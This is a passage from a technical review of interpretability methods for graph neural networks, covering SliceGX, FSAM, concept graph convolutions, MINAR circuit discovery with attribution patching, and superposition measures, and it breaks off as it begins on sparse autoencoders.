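A short list of strong walks can also be misleading. Xiong and colleagues point out that many weak unit-level walks can add up to a strong node-level walk, so the strongest walks of each kind may visit different nodes. Another option is to sum the unit-level walks over the nodes, which leaves only the units. This reduces the 100 walks in the first graph to a single chain from unit 9 to unit 11, but positive and negative walks over different nodes can now cancel. Such chains resemble circuits, which the next section covers.

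### Stopping the network early

All these traces explain the final prediction. In *SliceGX*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead explain what the network would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. They pass the activations of layer l directly to the final predictor, then search for a small connected subgraph that either is enough to produce the resulting prediction or changes it when removed. The search favours nodes that influence many others and have varied activations. The output for each layer is a subgraph, so SliceGX traces nodes.

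In one example, a three-layer GCN labelled a fraudulent review as benign, although the label was correct when the predictor was applied after the first or second layer. The third layer's subgraph included a benign review three steps away that the second layer's did not, and Yu and colleagues identify this review as the likely cause. They suggest retraining the third layer or using only two layers.

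The main comparison used three-layer GCNs and 100 test nodes from each of six datasets. Removing the explanatory subgraph should lower the probability of the predicted class a lot, and keeping only that subgraph should lower it little.

| Dataset | Drop after removal: SliceGX | Best other method | Drop when only the subgraph remains: SliceGX | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
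| Cora | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| YelpChi (reviews) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Amazon | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

These figures are for the last layer only. For earlier layers, Yu and colleagues compared SliceGX with two other methods, and SliceGX did better at every layer. The explanations could also be large, with up to 5% of all nodes. In Cora, that is about 135 documents, which may be much of what a three-layer network can use for one document.

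A more basic problem is that training fits the predictor to the last layer. Nothing makes unit 5 of the first layer respond to the same thing as unit 5 of the third. If unit 5 marks fraud in the third layer but counts neighbours in the first, the predictor treats a high count as evidence of fraud. A wrong label at an early layer may come from this mismatch rather than from an error in the network's processing.

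### Units that are active together

Functional-Semantic Activation Mapping (FSAM) traces units by correlation. In *Towards Semantic Understanding of GNN Layers Embedding with Functional Semantic Activation Mapping*, Raj and Mileo draw a separate diagram for each layer, with the units as its nodes. They connect two units if their activations rise and fall together across the nodes of the input graph, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation. They then use a standard algorithm to sort the units into communities, match communities across layers by looking for units with similar activations, and relate each unit to the classes the network predicts.

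In experiments on GCNs with different numbers of layers, each with 32 units, classes whose active units overlapped more tended to be confused more often. Among the classes of computer science authors, for example, theory was grouped with programming languages in the one-layer network but with machine learning in the three-layer network.

Raj and Mileo report that extra layers can raise accuracy while units become less specific to one class, so that a network makes correct predictions for the wrong reasons. The table gives their results. They interpret a higher correlation as more overlap between the classes' units.

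| Dataset | Layers | Accuracy | Mistakes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Photos | 1 | 0.95 | 452 | 0.681 |
| | 2 | 0.96 | 410 | 0.650 |
| | 3 | 0.94 | 497 | 0.752 |
| | 4 | 0.93 | 406 | 0.780 |
| Amazon Computers | 1 | 0.89 | 452 | 0.683 |
| | 2 | 0.91 | 410 | 0.630 |
| | 3 | 0.88 | 397 | 0.785 |
| | 4 | 0.86 | 406 | 0.917 |
| Coauthor CS | 1 | 0.98 | 1,318 | 0.589 |
| | 2 | 0.97 | 1,388 | 0.756 |
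| | 3 | 0.96 | 1,410 | 0.819 |
| | 4 | 0.95 | 1,542 | 0.834 |

The accuracy figures do not support this claim. Accuracy rose only from one layer to two on the Amazon datasets, where the correlation fell. In every other step, accuracy fell and the correlation rose. The mistake counts fit the claim in places. On Amazon Computers, the three-layer network made the fewest mistakes and had a higher correlation than the networks with one or two layers. But it also had a lower accuracy than the one-layer network, which made more mistakes, so the mistake counts and accuracy figures contradict each other. The four-layer network's accuracy is also inconsistent, at 89% in the text and 86% in the table. The safer conclusion is that greater depth mostly came with more overlap and lower accuracy, as oversmoothing would predict.

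Even with consistent figures, FSAM would not show information moving between units. Two units may have similar activations because both receive the same input, without either affecting the other or the prediction.

### Passing messages between concepts

Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, build a network that is easier to trace from the start. After each layer, a scaled softmax turns a node's activations into a concept vector q, which assigns the node to a concept in the same way as in *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*. The next layer then passes these vectors as messages. In the pure version, the update at node j is

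q′(j) = softmax( Σ_i [ (1 − γ)·A(i,j) + γ·α(i,j) ] · W·q(i) + b )

The sum runs over j and its neighbours. A(i,j) is the usual GCN edge weight, and α(i,j) is an attention weight computed from the two concept vectors. W, b and γ are learned, and γ (unrelated to the γ in LRP) sets the balance between graph structure and attention. A second version mixes the concept vectors with ordinary activations before sending them.

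This design traces concepts by showing, for every layer, which concept a node has, which concepts its neighbours had one layer earlier, and how much weight each neighbour received. The concepts have no names, so a person still has to work out what each one means by looking at the nodes that share it.

Magister and Liò compared both versions with GCN and GAT on eleven datasets. In the table, completeness is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only the concepts of the last layer.

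| Dataset | Accuracy: mixed | Accuracy: pure | Accuracy: GCN | Completeness: mixed | Completeness: pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 98.9% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 96.7% | 84.6% |
| BA-Community | 69.6% | 82.7% | 70.6% | 67.2% | 74.2% |
| Grid-House | 55.4% | 55.5% | 63.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Mutagenicity | 77.4% | 77.7% | 75.6% | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| Reddit-Binary | 87.6% | 84.8% | 73.0% | 84.5% | 80.9% |

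The concept layers usually matched or beat the GCN, so concepts can be traced without losing accuracy. An exception is Grid-House, where the network has to recognise whether a graph contains one of two motifs or both. All the networks did badly on it, and the concepts were useless for the task. On the node classification datasets, completeness rose from layer to layer, which suggests the concepts became more useful as the receptive field grew.

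However, a trace may explain little, as one example from BA-Shapes shows. In the second layer of the pure version, a node at the bottom of a house received messages from three neighbours. The two in the house had higher attention weights (0.48 and 0.34) than the one outside it (0.18), but γ was only 0.10, so the ordinary edge weights mattered far more than attention. All three neighbours also had the same concept vector. The trace therefore could not distinguish messages from inside the house from those from outside it.

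## Can the units and connections behind a computation be isolated?

A trace follows the information behind one prediction on one graph, while a circuit is a small set of connected units that reproduces a behaviour of the network on many graphs. A proposed circuit is sufficient if the behaviour remains when researchers delete everything else, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when they delete only the circuit.

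A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. In the earlier example, unit a has four copies and the readout caps their sum at 1. The connections through any one copy are sufficient to score nitrobenzene correctly, so no single copy is necessary.

He and colleagues developed MINAR, which they say is the first automated circuit search for GNNs. It searches for circuits made of individual units. It scores every connection in the diagram from the first section, which has one copy of each unit, and builds a circuit from high-scoring connections.

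### Scoring the connections

Activation patching is the direct way to score a connection. It uses a clean input and a corrupted input that lacks the information of interest. The experimenter runs the network on the clean input, replaces one connection's value with its value from the corrupted run, and records how much the output changes. Each connection needs a separate run, and the smallest network in the study has 18,240 connections.

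Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a shortcut for language models called edge attribution patching (EAP). It estimates the effects of all connections from one forward pass on each input and one backward pass. In MINAR, the score of the connection from unit i to unit j is

EAP(i→j) = ( z′ᵢ − zᵢ ) · ∂L/∂zⱼ

Here zᵢ and z′ᵢ are the activations of unit i on the clean and the corrupted input. L measures how far apart the network's two outputs are, and the gradient is the rate at which L changes with unit j.

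The two-step version of unit a shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose the clean input is nitrobenzene and the corrupted input is the same molecule with both oxygens relabelled as carbons. The connection from q to a carries the number of oxygen neighbours, which falls from 2 to 0 at the nitrogen. If we use the score y in place of L, the gradient on the clean molecule is 1, so EAP estimates that the score will change by −2. Actually patching the connection lowers the score only from 1 to 0, because the ReLU prevents a from going below 0.

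*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combines EAP with integrated gradients. This version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m inputs along the path from the corrupted input to the clean one. In the example, unit a is active on only half of this path, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the score is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which equals the true effect. EAP-IG takes about m times as long as EAP, and He and colleagues use m = 20.

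Errors like the one in the example are common. In a small language model, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates matched the effects measured by real patching only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. On two of three tasks, EAP still recovered published circuits better than a slower method based on real patching. Hanna and colleagues warn that overlap with a known circuit is not enough, because circuits from EAP and EAP-IG both overlapped strongly with reference circuits, but those from EAP-IG preserved the model's behaviour better.

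*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to nonlinear functions later in the network. Zhang and Wang correct it with second derivatives, and a version that takes five steps from one activation to the other reduced the error by up to 82% in a large language model. The single-step correction would not help in the nitrobenzene example, because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Its second derivative at the clean input is 0, so the estimate stays at −2. Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction relative to the estimate. Here it would be 0, which wrongly marks the estimate as reliable.

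Using EAP between single units has a further problem. In a language model, a connection adds one component's output directly to another's input, but a connection between two units also has a weight, so a change in unit i affects unit j in proportion to that weight. The published MINAR formula leaves the weight out, so even a connection with a weight of 0 could get a high score.

### From scores to a circuit

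Each connection in a GNN has a score at every node. MINAR averages these scores over the nodes of each graph, then over all graphs, and takes the absolute value of the result. In nitrobenzene, the q-to-a connection has a score of −1 at the nitrogen and 0 at the other 13 atoms, so its average over the molecule is −1/14.

MINAR then builds the circuit from complete paths:

1. It takes the highest-scoring connection that is not yet in the circuit.
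2. Among all paths from the network's inputs to its outputs that use this connection, it finds the one with the highest total score.
3. It adds the whole path to the circuit.

It repeats these steps until it has added K paths or run out of connections. Methods that keep only the highest-scoring connections can return incomplete paths. A circuit made of complete paths can run as a network of its own, which makes it easy to test.

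### Shortest paths with ten connections

He and colleagues first tested MINAR on a task with a known algorithm. Bellman–Ford finds each node's distance from a source node. It starts with a distance of 0 at the source and a large number everywhere else, here 1,000. In each step, every node v updates its distance:

d(v) ← minimum over neighbours u of [ d(u) + w(u,v) ]

Here w(u,v) is the weight, or length, of the edge, and each node counts as its own neighbour. The GNN had two layers, for two steps of the algorithm, and combined messages by taking their minimum. It was trained on graphs with at most six nodes and tested on 300 graphs with up to 200 nodes. An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of all the GNN's weights to the training loss, pushed unneeded weights towards 0. The corrupted inputs had edge weights of 0 and swapped starting values, with 1,000 at the source and 0 elsewhere.

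MINAR found a circuit of 10 of the 18,240 connections. On its own, the circuit had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Without the circuit, the loss rose to about 21,871, which shows that the network no longer works. The size of this loss is hard to interpret as an error in distance, because the loss adds up |1 − true distance / predicted distance| over the nodes and grows without limit as predictions approach 0.

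Ten is also the smallest possible number of nonzero weights. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, prove that a network of this design needs at least mL + mK + K, where K is the number of steps, L is the number of message-passing layers, and m is the number of layers inside each of the functions M and U. With all three equal to 2, this gives 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. The last 2 is needed because M must read both the neighbour's distance and the edge weight in each step.

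The L1 penalty made this circuit easy to find. Ranking connections by the size of their weights, without running the network on any graph, also recovered the ten. The experiment therefore confirms that MINAR can find a known circuit, but it doesn't show that attribution scores are necessary to find it.

The weights of a small circuit can also show how it works. In a variant of the experiment, nodes did not count as their own neighbours, so the update function had to compare a node's old distance x with the best distance n offered by its neighbours. The circuit had 17 connections and used the identity

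min(n, x) = n − ReLU(n − x)

For n = 7 and x = 5, this gives 7 − 2 = 5. One unit computed approximately a multiple of ReLU(n − x), and later connections subtracted it. The unit is active at nodes whose old distance is shorter than any offer, but describing it only by those nodes would omit its role as a correction.

The small circuit took longer to form than the ability to solve the task. In the main experiment, the full network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 epochs, but the final ten connections did not work by themselves until about epoch 3,000. MINAR found these sufficient circuits along the way:

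| Epoch | Connections in the circuit | Circuit's test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| 3,000 and later | 10 | 0.0545 (final network) |

He and colleagues conclude that the extra connections were working parts of the circuit until the L1 penalty made them unnecessary. The search is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit, so fewer than 73 connections might have been enough at epoch 1,000. Still, good test results do not mean that a network has reached its simplest form.

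Four more training runs from different starting weights produced circuits that worked the same way but used different units, so a unit's number in one network can't be used to find the unit with the same role in another.

### A shortcut behind perfect accuracy

In a second experiment, the network also had to predict whether each node was reachable from the source within two steps. For this task, each node received an extra input feature that was 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere. The trained network classified every test node correctly.

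MINAR's circuit for both tasks had 11 of 18,432 connections, almost the same as the circuit for distances alone. It did not compute reachability separately. Instead, the output was

reachability = 2.6463 − 0.2927 · (unit 58)

Unit 58 holds the distance, up to a scaling factor. The network classifies a node as reachable when this unit is below about 9.04, so a node that is reachable only over very long edges could get the wrong label. This error did not appear on the test graphs, although many were far larger than the training graphs.

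The circuit alone classified 98.3% of nodes correctly, so other connections must account for the remaining 1.7%. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 82.0%, the same as labeling every node reachable.

An input-level method could have raised the same suspicion by showing that the reachability feature hardly matters, but it would not have shown that both outputs depend on the same unit.

### Seven algorithms in one network

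The third network was more typical, with less sparse weights and imperfect accuracy. He and colleagues trained it on seven graph algorithms at once. Each task had its own input and output layers, but all shared a two-layer GNN with 99,712 connections, which the network applied repeatedly. The tasks included breadth-first and depth-first search, which explore a graph in different orders, and Prim's algorithm, which finds the tree with the lowest total edge weight that connects all nodes. Others were to find articulation points and bridges, which are nodes and edges, respectively, whose individual removal disconnects the graph.

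| Task | What the corrupted input lacks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Source, node positions | 98.25% |
| Depth-first search | Source, node positions | 36.42% |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | Source, node positions, edge weights | 81.50% |
| Bellman–Ford | Source, node positions, edge weights | 82.55% |
| Prim | Source, node positions, edge weights | 48.18% |
| Articulation points | Node positions | 97.42% |
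| Bridges | Node positions | 88.22% |

The node positions are numbers between 0 and 1 that each node receives as an input feature.

He and colleagues rate the circuits by two kinds of fidelity. Positive fidelity is the share of nodes whose output changes when the circuit is removed, so a high value means the circuit is necessary. Negative fidelity is the share whose output changes when only the circuit remains, so a low value means it is sufficient. (The published formulas subtract these shares from 1, which reverses their meaning, but the results caption gives the intended direction.) The characterization score is the harmonic mean of positive fidelity and 1 minus negative fidelity. For example, a positive fidelity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.9 if negative fidelity is 0.1, but 0.18 if negative fidelity is also 0.9.

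On most tasks, every gradient-based score found better circuits than weight size did. The simplest, the gradient of L with respect to the connection's weight, often beat EAP and EAP-IG. One possible reason is that the fidelity test deletes connections, whereas EAP estimates the effect of giving them corrupted values. The weight gradient depends on the clean activation, which is the signal deletion removes.

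Related tasks shared connections. Circuits for the three algorithms that use edge weights overlapped strongly. So did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges, and the standard methods for finding the last two use depth-first search. The corrupted inputs could explain part of the overlap in the first group, because all three algorithms had the same information removed. They explain the second group less well, because depth-first search also lost its source. The overlap measure counts connections with large weights more heavily, so a few strong connections that every task uses could raise the overlap between any two tasks.

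### Several circuits for one behaviour

He and colleagues did not look for a second circuit in the same network, though one can exist even in a tiny network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose output is the XOR of six units (1 if an odd number of them are 1). Unit 1 holds x₂, units 2 and 3 both hold x₁, units 4 and 5 both hold x₁ XOR x₂, and unit 6 is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂. Unit 1 alone gives this output, and so do units 2 and 4 together.

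The example also shows why "minimal" needs a definition. Removing any one unit from the circuit of units 1, 2 and 3 changes its output, but removing units 2 and 3 together does not. A search that removes one unit at a time would therefore keep all three units, although unit 1 alone gives the same output.

In 2026, several studies found the same problem in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that predict the right name after text such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". By penalising connections that an earlier circuit used, they found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both were 100% accurate but shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of all those in either circuit.

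Removing either circuit from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing. Yet removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second's connections in place. Either the 96 connections they share are essential to both, or the remaining connections outside the second circuit interfere with it. Either way, a circuit can be sufficient and necessary by the usual tests without being the only one.

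Chen, Jin and colleagues also found three connections that were 86.7% accurate by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

Different circuits can use the same method of computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for copying words of different frequencies. The circuits differed, but connections found only for one frequency range helped with the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as with their own. A single task can also involve several mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on another.

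Most of these circuits consist of large components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared them with circuits of single units, which were more specific to a task but much less consistent within it.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 units. In 28 cases, giving the whole group its activations from a related question changed the model's answer. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

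Another of Yavuz's experiments casts doubt on tests that delete parts of a network. Setting 12 units to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other questions had almost no effect. The model depended on the signal from these units, but the signal was nearly the same for every question. The necessity test by He and colleagues has the same weakness. The theorem and the readable weights make up for it in the case of Bellman–Ford, but the network with seven algorithms has neither.

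### What a motif circuit would need

MINAR's corrupted graphs keep all nodes and edges and change only their features. This can destroy a nitro group by relabelling its atoms, but it can't remove a motif that consists only of structure, such as a triangle in a graph whose nodes all have the same features. Setting all features to zero would disturb everything the network computes, so high scores would not single out the connections that detect triangles.

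The problem already affects two of the seven tasks. Articulation points and bridges depend only on the graph's structure, so the clean and corrupted graphs have the same correct answers. The circuits for these tasks therefore contain connections that respond to node positions, and these may not be the connections that detect the structure. In an appendix, He and colleagues suggest changing the graph structure as well, particularly for these two tasks, but do not try it.

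The degree-preserving swaps from the fifth section would be a suitable corruption. They keep every node, so activations can still be compared node by node. EAP-IG would also need graphs between the clean and the corrupted one, in which old edges fade out as new ones fade in. These graphs are easy to define if the network sums its messages, but all of He and colleagues' networks use a minimum or maximum, and a partly faded edge has no obvious meaning there.

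The choice of swap also affects which connections the circuit contains. In chloronitrobenzene, the swap leaves the nitrogen with one oxygen, so the connection from q to a scores −1. The connection from p to a scores 0 because the atom is still a nitrogen. If we delete p's connection, unit a computes ReLU(2 − 4) = 0 and fails to detect the nitro group. If we instead give that connection its value from the corrupted molecule, which is still 3, unit a works normally. The circuit without p is therefore sufficient when we substitute the corrupted value, but not when we delete the connection. A second corruption that relabels the nitrogen would show that unit a also depends on p.

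Redundancy is likely to cause more trouble for motifs than it did for shortest paths. If any one of the duplicate nitro detectors in the MUTAG network is enough to keep the predicted class, MINAR could return a circuit through any of them, and removing that circuit would change few predictions. Training with an L1 penalty might leave only one detector, but it would produce a different network from the one that needed explaining.

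Averaging over nodes is another obstacle, because a motif may involve only a few nodes, while every reachable node takes part in a shortest-path computation. In a molecule with 100 atoms, a connection that scores 1 at one nitro nitrogen and 0 elsewhere averages 0.01, so it ranks below a connection that scores 0.02 at every atom. Positive and negative scores can also cancel, because MINAR takes the absolute value last. He and colleagues note that other kinds of pooling could replace the mean. A sum would not change the ranking within a molecule, but taking the largest absolute score over the nodes would put the nitro connection first.

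## Why do units respond to several motifs, and can the mixture be separated?

A circuit is easiest to interpret if each of its units responds to only one motif. In network B from the second section, units u and w each respond to both nitro groups and amines. Their activations are 1 and 2 at a nitro group, and 2 and 1 at an amine. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties.

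We can still tell the two groups apart in B by looking at both activations together. The nitro group has the direction (1, 2) and the amine group has (2, 1). In network A, the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each lies along the axis of one unit. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine between the nitro and amine directions is 0.8 in B and 0 in A.

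### More features than units

One reason units respond to several motifs is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Here, a feature is any property the network represents, such as "in a triangle", not a node feature of the input. A layer with m units has at most m perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap.

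Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, with two features f₁ and f₂ stored in one activation:

h = f₁ − f₂

A later layer can recover the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This readout is wrong only when both features are present, because then h = 0. If each feature is present independently in 1% of cases, the readout explains 99% of the variance in each. A linear readout explains at most 50%, so a low R² from a linear probe does not prove that a feature is absent.

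In a graph network, features that never occur at the same node can still cancel when activations are pooled. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 at every nitro nitrogen, −1 at every amine nitrogen and 0 at every other atom. No nitrogen belongs to both groups, so the unit represents both perfectly at the nodes. But sum pooling gives nitroaniline, which has one of each, 1 − 1 = 0, the same as benzene.

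Units can also be polysemantic without superposition. If we rotate network A's activations by 45 degrees, both units respond to both groups, but the groups' directions remain perpendicular. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by directions instead of units. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Barez and colleagues warn that polysemantic units do not prove superposition, because such units can arise even when a layer has enough units for all its features.

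Pertl and colleagues expect superposition in graph networks because each round of message passing mixes features from many neighbours into a layer of fixed width. They believe their study of it is the first systematic one.

### Finding and comparing directions

Pertl and colleagues find directions in two ways. The first uses a linear probe for a concept such as "in a triangle". The probe has one weight for each unit, and the vector of weights, scaled to length 1, is the concept's direction. The second averages the pooled activations of all graphs in a class, which works only for classes in the network's task.

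A probe's direction can differ from the direction in which the network stores a feature. In network B, the formula that recovers a exactly is (2w − u)/3, so the probe's weights for u and w have the direction (−1, 2), while the network stores the nitro group in the direction (1, 2). The negative weight cancels the amine's contribution. For the amine, the probe's direction is (2, −1) and the stored direction is (2, 1). The cosine between the two probes is therefore −0.8, although the cosine between the stored features is +0.8.

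To measure superposition, Pertl and colleagues write k directions as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂, and so on. These describe how far the rows together extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank estimates how many axes the features use:

effective rank = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

Network B has singular values of 1.34 and 0.45, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the effective rank is 1.75. The number of features per axis is k divided by the effective rank.

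The next measure compares the average squared cosine between features, c, with two reference values:

normalised overlap = (c − μ) / (1/r − μ), where μ = max( 0, (k − r) / (r(k − 1)) )

Here r is the effective rank, rounded up. Random directions in r dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/r, and μ is the lowest average that k directions can have. A normalised overlap of 0 means the directions overlap as little as possible, 1 means they overlap as much as random directions do, and higher values mean they overlap more than random directions.

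Finally, axis alignment measures how closely features line up with single units. It is the largest absolute coordinate of each feature's direction divided by that direction's length, averaged over all the directions.

| Directions | Effective rank | Features per axis | Normalised overlap | Axis alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network A, rotated by 45° | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
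| Network B | 1.75 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 0.89 |
| Three directions 120° apart, one along a unit | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.91 |

The last row has more features than units but no more overlap than necessary. In the second row, the first three measures show no superposition, although both units are mixed. Only axis alignment depends on the units' directions, so it is the measure relevant to explaining single units.

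The lowest possible axis alignment in a layer of d units is 1/√d, which a direction has when it uses all units equally. Pertl and colleagues give this minimum as the value for random directions. In a layer of 16 units, the minimum is 0.25, but random directions average about 0.5, so an alignment of 0.5 is not evidence that features favour single units.

### Four cycle lengths in sixteen units

Pertl and colleagues built a dataset in which each graph contains several cycles of three to six nodes each. No two cycles share a node, short paths connect them, and the only node feature is the node's degree. The network has to predict whether the graph contains both a triangle and a hexagon and, separately, whether it contains both a square and a pentagon.

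They trained three-layer networks with 16 units per layer, using 250 random seeds for each architecture. For each cycle length, they then fitted one probe to the last layer's activations at single nodes ("is this node in a triangle?") and another to the pooled activations ("does this graph contain a triangle?"). The table shows how often the probes had nearly the same or opposite directions (absolute cosine above 0.9).

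| Network | Pooling | Nodes: at least one pair | Nodes: all pairs | Graphs: at least one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | mean | 87.8% | 15.1% | 44.9% |
| GCN | max | 78.8% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| GIN | mean | 44.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| GIN | max | 41.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| GAT | mean | 64.1% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GAT | max | 63.0% | 0.7% | 12.2% |

Sixteen units are enough for four perpendicular directions, and two random directions in 16 dimensions have an absolute cosine above 0.9 less than once in a million times. So neither a shortage of units nor chance explains the sharing. Some networks had perfect test accuracy even though their directions overlapped strongly.

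The absolute value hides whether two features lie at the same end of a direction or at opposite ends. Features at opposite ends can still be told apart, like the nitro and amine groups in the single unit above, but features at the same end cannot. The node-level cosines were positive on average for triangles with squares and for pentagons with hexagons, so the probes in each pair gave high scores to many of the same nodes.

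### Why neighbouring lengths align

Pertl and colleagues explain the alignment by closed walks, which return to the node where they started. Without its nonlinear functions, a network with L layers computes approximately

H ≈ Σₖ Ãᵏ X Θₖ, for k from 0 to L

X holds the node features, Ã is the adjacency matrix with scaled entries, and each Θₖ is a matrix of learned weights. The entries of Ãᵏ describe walks of k steps, and those on its diagonal describe closed walks, which end at the node where they started. Cycles of different lengths share many closed walks. Every node of a plain cycle has two closed walks of two steps, whatever the cycle's length. A node has eight closed walks of four steps in a square and six in a triangle, pentagon or hexagon. Detectors for cycles of different lengths therefore have to rely largely on the same walks.

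This explanation is incomplete because the formula adds up features over all walks from a node, and the network cannot separate the closed walks from the rest. Three layers also allow walks of only three steps, and going round a square takes four.

The way the dataset was built suggests a simpler explanation. Each cycle joins the rest of the graph at one node, which has a higher degree than the others in the cycle. Both of the other nodes in a triangle are next to this junction, compared with two of three in a square, two of four in a pentagon and two of five in a hexagon. A unit that responds to the average degree nearby would therefore tend to be most active in triangles and least active in hexagons. Probes for neighbouring lengths would point in similar directions, and those for triangles and hexagons in opposite directions. This fits the results, in which distant lengths had cosines near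 zero or slightly below it. Joining some cycles to the graph at several nodes would break the link between cycle length and nearby degree.

After pooling, the directions follow the task more closely. In GIN with mean pooling, triangles align with hexagons, the pair that the first label requires. The mix of graphs may contribute to this alignment, because 80% of the graphs with a triangle also contain a hexagon, compared with 62.5% of all graphs. But it cannot fully explain the alignment, because the same percentages hold for squares and pentagons, whose directions were opposed.

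### Pooling and single units

Pertl and colleagues conclude that max pooling reduces sharing. At the node level, sharing fell for all three architectures, but if each row of the table covers about 250 runs, only GCN's decrease is clearly larger than chance would explain. At the graph level, sharing fell for GCN but rose from 1.1% to 9.2% for GIN. It also rose for GAT, from 10.0% to 12.2%, but that increase could be due to chance.

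They argue that a maximum cannot record two motifs in one unit. If a unit has an activation of 1 at both triangles and hexagons, its maximum is 1 whether the graph contains one or both, so training should push the motifs onto separate units. The increase for GIN is hard to reconcile with this argument because the argument concerns pooled activations.

Max pooling removes some of the freedom to mix units. With sum or mean pooling, mixing units before pooling gives the same result as mixing them after, which is why networks A and B can compute the same score. With max pooling, A still gives nitroaniline a score of 1 + 1 = 2, but B gives it (2 + 2)/3 = 4/3, because the maximum of u is 2, at the amine, and the maximum of w is 2, at the nitro group.

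Between the mean and the maximum lies a family of power means. For N nodes with activations x(v) that are never negative, the pooled activation is

( Σ_v x(v)ᵖ / N )^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the mean, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. For activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0, it is 1 with p = 1, 2 with p = 2, and close to 4 with a very large p. The gradient at each node is proportional to x(v)ᵖ⁻¹, so all nodes get the same gradient when p = 1, but larger activations receive larger updates during training when p > 1. With p = 2, for example, a node with twice the activation gets twice the gradient.

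To test the effect on single units, Pertl and colleagues used a second dataset, in which every graph is a chain of 20 nodes. Each node has one of 16 types or none, and the network predicts, for each type, whether two adjacent nodes share it. Axis alignment generally increased as p rose above 1. The increase was clearest in the pooled activations when they used the power mean for pooling. Using it instead to combine neighbours' messages in the last layer also increased alignment at the nodes and reduced the number of features per axis there.

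Noise may explain why single units are favoured. Taking a maximum over many nodes picks out the largest noise value for each unit. That noise can easily exceed the small values of a feature spread over many units, but is less likely to exceed the one large value of an equally strong feature in a single unit. In a simulation with random noise, directions along single units lost less information than random directions.

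### Wider layers and unused dimensions

Adding units reduces overlap, but not steadily. On the chains, Pertl and colleagues varied the width of the last hidden layer and trained 16 networks for each setting. Overlap fell as the layer widened, rose when the number of units was close to the number of classes (16), and then fell again. They attribute the rise to the network using extra units to form new features. Before this stage, and again once all the features have formed, the network uses extra units to spread existing features further apart.

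In wide layers, the class directions in the pooled activations were close to the best possible arrangement, while directions at single nodes were often no better arranged than random ones. Some sharing of dimensions is unavoidable in layers with fewer than 32 units, because the node probes tested for 32 concepts ("is type t" and "next to type t" for each of the 16 types).

A network may also leave some of its dimensions unused, which Pertl and colleagues call rank collapse. They count the dimensions in which the pooled activations vary noticeably, and consider a network collapsed if it has fewer of these than learned features. The features then have to overlap, however many units the layer has, but the network can still be highly accurate.

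Two causes have been identified for dimensions going unused. The first is that a ReLU can set a unit to zero on every graph, which removes its dimension. Replacing the final ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, made this much less common. The second is that the training loss favours class directions more than 90 degrees apart. For example, two class directions 120 degrees apart have a cosine of −0.5. If one of them moves partly into an unused dimension, the cosine may rise to −0.4, which increases the loss. Training therefore tends to undo the move unless the new dimension improves predictions enough to compensate.

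Pertl and colleagues recommend somewhat wider layers, leaky ReLUs in the final layers and sharper pooling. These choices are made before training, so they don't help to explain a network that has already been trained.

### Sparse autoencoders

For an existing network, researchers try to separate the mixture with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a list of activations h as a longer list z and then reconstructs h from z:

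z = ReLU( W_enc (h − b) + b_enc )

ĥ = W_dec z + b

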